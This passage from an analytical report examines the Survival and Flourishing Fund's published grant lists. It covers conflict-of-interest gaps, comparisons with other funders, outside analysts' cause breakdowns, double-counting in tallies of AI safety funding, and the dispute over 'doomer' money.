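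Conflict rules can also reduce a grant, and the reduction is just as hard to see. In 2021 Mowshowitz had to step aside from decisions about Lightcone, and he believed it lost a good deal of money he would otherwise have given. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, was another of the six Recommenders in that round. The two rows for Lightcone total $880,000 and don't show how many Recommenders were free to fund it.

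Readers can find some other connections by comparing rows with biographies on the same page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page describes Andrew Critch, who established SFF, as the volunteer president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. That charity was recommended $549,000 for its own work in 2026. In 2024, the Initiative Committee listed a $200,000 "unconditional gift" from Tallinn to Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender for Tallinn's money that year. The gift bears on how independent a Recommender is of the Funder, though it is not a conflict over any particular application. SFF deserves credit for listing the gift, but it gives no date or explanation.

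### How other grantmakers compare

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks to humanity, once published much more. In 2019 it wrote a rationale for each grant, but it later made public reports optional. Its managers expected to fund many people they already knew, so they planned to allow most of these grants but disclose the relevant connections. That approach would suit SFF, which draws on a similarly small field.

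Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that Moskovitz helped create, publishes a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy. The summary covers what counts as a conflict, how staff disclose and resolve one, and what happens when it affects a grant investigation. Readers can therefore learn the rules, though they cannot see every decision.

Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors to coordinate their giving, takes another approach. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* anticipated about $20 million in grants in the first round. It says that funders can follow the evaluators they choose, bring their own or pick organisations directly, and that participation depends on being trusted to keep information confidential. Donors could therefore learn more from one another without making the reasons for grants public.

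### Should SFF publish its reasons?

One argument for confidentiality is that it lets people speak freely, which is why SFC keeps its advisers' individual answers private. Recommenders also have reason to be careful in a field where the people they evaluate may be friends, colleagues or future employers. Applicants may submit sensitive plans, and a published criticism could hurt their chances with other donors. Publishing detailed reasons could also show future applicants what to say, or lead other donors to copy a hasty judgement.

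Writing 88 careful explanations would also take time from recommenders, who already have too little to investigate every application.

But if nobody writes up the Recommenders' research, most donors can't use it. Other Funders may repeat the same work or mistake a large grant for broad approval. Publishing the reasons would also let applicants and outside experts correct mistakes, which matters more when decisions rest on quick impressions.

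These arguments are stronger against publishing everything than against publishing a little. Eight organisations received recommendations of more than $1 million each in 2025, together accounting for a third of the money. Writing a paragraph on each would take far less time than writing 88 rationales. A supporter could write it, anonymously if they preferred, and the recipient could check it for sensitive details. SFF could also publish its conflict rules and the number of Recommenders who stepped aside from each of these decisions. For MIRI, that number would be strong evidence of whether Bourgon and Soares took part.

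## How have outsiders used the data?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the amount of each grant but not the cause it supports, and it rarely explains why it made the grant. Analysts, donors and critics have supplied their own classifications and assumptions, some of which fit the published lists better than others.

### Sorting the 2025 round by cause

One analyst posted a breakdown of the 2025 round on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Because "General support" can cover anything an organisation does, the analyst skimmed the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each one or two causes.

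For each cause, the minimum counts only organisations that the analyst was highly confident worked mainly or only on that cause. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had it as one of two causes. The best guess is the average of the minimum and maximum.

| Cause | Minimum ($ million) | Average ($ million) | Maximum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.17 | 29.40 | 30.62 |
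| Biosecurity | 2.25 | 2.57 | 2.88 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Various | 1.32 | 2.11 | 2.89 |
| **Total** | | **34.23** | |

The last group includes fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

Averaging the minimum and maximum for each cause splits each mixed organisation's money equally between its two causes. For example, a group that works on AI and biosecurity is left out of both minimums and counted in full in both maximums, so half its money is assigned to each cause. Only $2.46 million depends on this assumption. That is the gap between the minimum and maximum for AI, and the gaps for the other three causes add up to the same amount, so every mixed organisation had AI as one of its causes.

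AI's share of the round is therefore between 82% and 89%, with a best guess of 86%. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, an overview of donors, repeats the 86% without the range. The omission does little harm, because AI receives most of the money at either end of the range.

The range doesn't cover every kind of error. If an organisation works mainly on AI, all its money counts as AI money, even if some of it pays for other projects. The analyst admitted to not being an expert on most of these organisations, but expected corrections to change each share by no more than a few percentage points. The breakdown also counts Matching Pledges in full, and it doesn't separate technical AI research from policy work or public campaigning.

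The analyst classified organisations by their work over the previous two years, because many past recipients had recently moved into AI. This is sensible for a single round, but it makes comparisons over time difficult. A group that SFF funded in 2021 for work on nuclear war might count as an AI organisation today.

The post claims that AI used to receive the most money but not an absolute majority, which older estimates contradict. A yearly review of AI safety charities estimated that AI accounted for about $1.2 million of the $1.8 million in the first half of 2020, and $13.8 million of the $19.4 million in 2021. By those figures, AI already had a majority in both periods, and its share rose from about two-thirds in early 2020 to 86% in 2025.

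The same analyst's spreadsheet for 2024 is rougher. It has one column of guessed topics, with entries such as "AI?" and "?", and the topic is blank for many of the smaller recipients. Of $21.06 million in total, the analyst attributes about $15.0 million to AI, $0.6 million to biosecurity and $2.7 million to other causes. The total is $1.2 million higher than SFF's current figure for the round, perhaps because SFF revised its figures after the analyst copied them.

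### What donors infer from a grant

Donors will find it harder to tell whether a grant means that an organisation is good or that it still needs money. Larks, who for six years wrote the yearly review mentioned above, used SFF's figures mainly to describe SFF. The 2021 edition estimated that 75% of SFF's money that year had gone to things Larks would also have funded.

The review relied on the charities' published research to judge the charities themselves. It estimated how urgently they needed money by dividing their cash and pledged grants by the next year's budget, and it emailed them for information. An SFF row shows only part of a charity's cash and pledged grants and doesn't include its budget, so the lists alone could not have supported these estimates.

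Larks stopped writing the reviews partly because large donors had become so important. If a large donor already supports an organisation, a small gift may let that donor give less. If large donors have rejected a large organisation, a small donor who disagrees with them is probably wrong. A reviewer is also unlikely to know about the small organisations that large donors have missed.

Readers cannot tell from SFF's lists which organisations it rejected, because a missing organisation may never have applied. Even a known refusal can be misleading. Mowshowitz, who disclosed close ties to Lightcone, wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund it, although its own recommenders had found Lightcone highly effective. But two years later Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was listed as the funder of about $3 million to Lightcone through SFF.

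Matching Pledges, which SFF introduced later, weaken the argument that small gifts only replace large ones. While a pledge is open, an outside donation brings in more of Jaan Tallinn's money. The 2020 edition of the review nevertheless called matching for individual charities "somewhat dishonest". It also objected to a similar practice at Open Philanthropy, which sometimes paid only half or slightly more of what a charity needed. Charities then had to spend money on fundraising, and good projects could go short if no other donor stepped in. The same objection applies to SFF's pledges.

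In his guides for donors, Mowshowitz relies on what he learned as a Recommender instead of the published amounts. He rates his confidence in each organisation and estimates how much more money it could use: less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. Two recipients from 2024 show why these ratings can differ from the size of a grant:

| Organisation | SFF recommendation, 2024 | Mowshowitz's confidence | Further funding needed |
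|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | Low | Medium |
| Psychosecurity Ethics | $38,000 | High | None at the time |

Longview advises large donors, and the guide was about its conferences. All of its SFF money came from the Main Track, while Mowshowitz was in the Freedom Track. Psychosecurity Ethics, which holds summits on AI and psychological manipulation, was simply cheap to fund. Someone who treated the grant amounts as scores would have ranked the two organizations in the opposite order from the one Mowshowitz did.

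Mowshowitz warned that his estimates of need could soon be out of date. His 2025 guide combines applicants from two SFF rounds with organisations that never applied, so readers can't use it as a list of SFF's applicants.

### Adding SFF to totals for the field

An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, ranks SFF as the second-largest funder, after Open Philanthropy, with about $30 million for AI safety in 2023. The overview seems to draw on more than the master list. It lists $882,000 for Apollo Research that year, which matches the round page with Lightspeed's money included, whereas the master list has $643,000.

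The overview also tries to avoid counting money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund passes on money from other grantmakers, so the overview subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to it from Open Philanthropy's total. The overview doesn't mention a similar correction for SFF, which recommended $2.1 million to the same fund in 2021.

A 2026 directory of funders reports that SFF "donated" $35 million in 2025, which puts it third, after Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) at $400 million and Longview at $60 million. The figure is accurate as an announced total, but more than a quarter of it depended on matching. The directory's forecast for 2026 was $30 million, the middle of SFF's estimate for all its rounds, but the main round alone came to more than twice that.

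Databases that copy SFF's lists have to fit them into categories designed for other organisations. Longterm Wiki, for example, recorded yearly totals as SFF's "revenue". It used software to match grants to a 471-row snapshot of SFF's master list.

| Year | "Revenue" in Longterm Wiki ($ million) | SFF's announced totals ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.9 | 2.01 (fourth quarter only) |
| 2020 | 5.7 | 5.45 |
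| 2021 | 19.6 | 19.37 |
| 2022 | 22.4 | 18.06 |
| 2023 | 31.7 | 42.29, or 32.67 without Lightspeed |

The label "revenue" is a bigger problem than the differences between the numbers, because SFF doesn't receive the donors' grant money. Longterm Wiki's own summary correctly describes SFF as coordinating donations without holding the assets. Anyone who added up revenue across the database could count a grant twice, once for SFF and again for the charity that received it.

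According to Longterm Wiki's profile of Vipul Naik, the mathematician created the Donations List Website, a database that tracks donations. Anyone importing SFF's rows into such a database has to decide how to divide a grant between two Funders, which date to use for a round that lasts months, and which cause to enter when SFF names none. Users of the database could then mistake these choices for information from SFF.

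### The dispute over "doomer" money

Critics of the AI safety movement have used funding totals to argue that a few rich donors created it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies tech culture, has spent years mapping groups that warn AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traces much of these groups' money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX.

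In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. As evidence, he pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt had identified as by far the largest donor, replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and job losses, which were not the dangers the billionaires talked about. If he is right, the donors' campaign probably did not cause most of the distrust.

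SFF's lists support part of the critics' case. Funding through SFF is highly concentrated, with Tallinn accounting for 83% of the money in the master list. But the lists do not show how much of the money paid for public campaigning or how that campaigning affected opinion. The difference between China and the United States could also have many causes besides philanthropy.

The billion-dollar figure adds money that one charity received to grants that other funders made. *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, includes a post in which Weiss-Blatt discusses two summaries of public data, with totals of $500 million and $883 million. She argues that both should be higher, at roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, because they left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI received that money as a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 and may not have spent all of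 it.

Weiss-Blatt's newer map, from October 2026, puts funding for the field at $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, recommendations and projections, and leaves out about $868 million, partly because of possible overlap. SFF's money could be counted twice in several ways.

| Money that could be counted twice | Amount ($ million) | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's grants through SFF in 2024 | 39.2 | SFF's lists and Tallinn's own yearly total |
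| Moskovitz's share of the 2026 main round | 29.0 | SFF's lists and a total for his giving |
| Lightspeed Grants | 9.6 | SFF's total for late 2023 and Lightspeed's own |
| FLI's money in SFF rounds | 2.5 | SFF's lists and FLI's income |
| SFF's 2021 support for the Long-Term Future Fund | 2.1 | SFF's lists and that fund's own grants |

Double-counting SFF's grants, however, could not have inflated the map's total by much. SFF's announced totals since 2019, together with the Initiative Committee's 2024 grants, come to about $226 million. If the map had counted all of that money twice, removing the duplicates would lower its total by about 8%.

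Combining different kinds of figures could also make the total too high or too low. A recommendation may include a Matching Pledge that nobody claimed, which would inflate the total. A projection based on SFF's estimates would probably be too low, since recent rounds have exceeded them. The $868 million that Weiss-Blatt left out equals 30% of her total, so her decisions about overlap affect the total far more than SFF's share does. The total is best read as a rough measure of the money connected with the field, including money that had not yet reached anyone.

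### Stories built on single grants

Some writers use individual grants to question a recipient's independence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls Tallinn the primary funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. It notes that he led an early investment round in the AI company Anthropic and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI. The article acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that the arrangement should be disclosed regardless.

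SFF's lists can confirm that Tallinn funds SaferAI. In 2024, for example, the round recommended $95,000 of his money for it. To show that he is its primary funder, the article would also need SaferAI's total income, which SFF doesn't publish. According to the round page, $72,000 of the $95,000 came from the simulated average of all the Recommenders, so the grant probably did not depend on one person's enthusiasm. This makes it less likely that Tallinn singled out SaferAI, but he still has a financial interest in a company that SaferAI might rate.

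News reports about pronatalism, a movement that encourages people to have more children, have cited SFF's $482,000 grant for Pronatalist.org. SFF's listing is good evidence that the organisation won support in an SFF round, and a journalist can fairly ask the donor about it. It is much weaker evidence that the donor shares the movement's views, because one keen Recommender can be enough to secure a large grant. The grant is also only about 0.2% of the money SFF has announced since 2019, so it is little guide to SFF's overall priorities.
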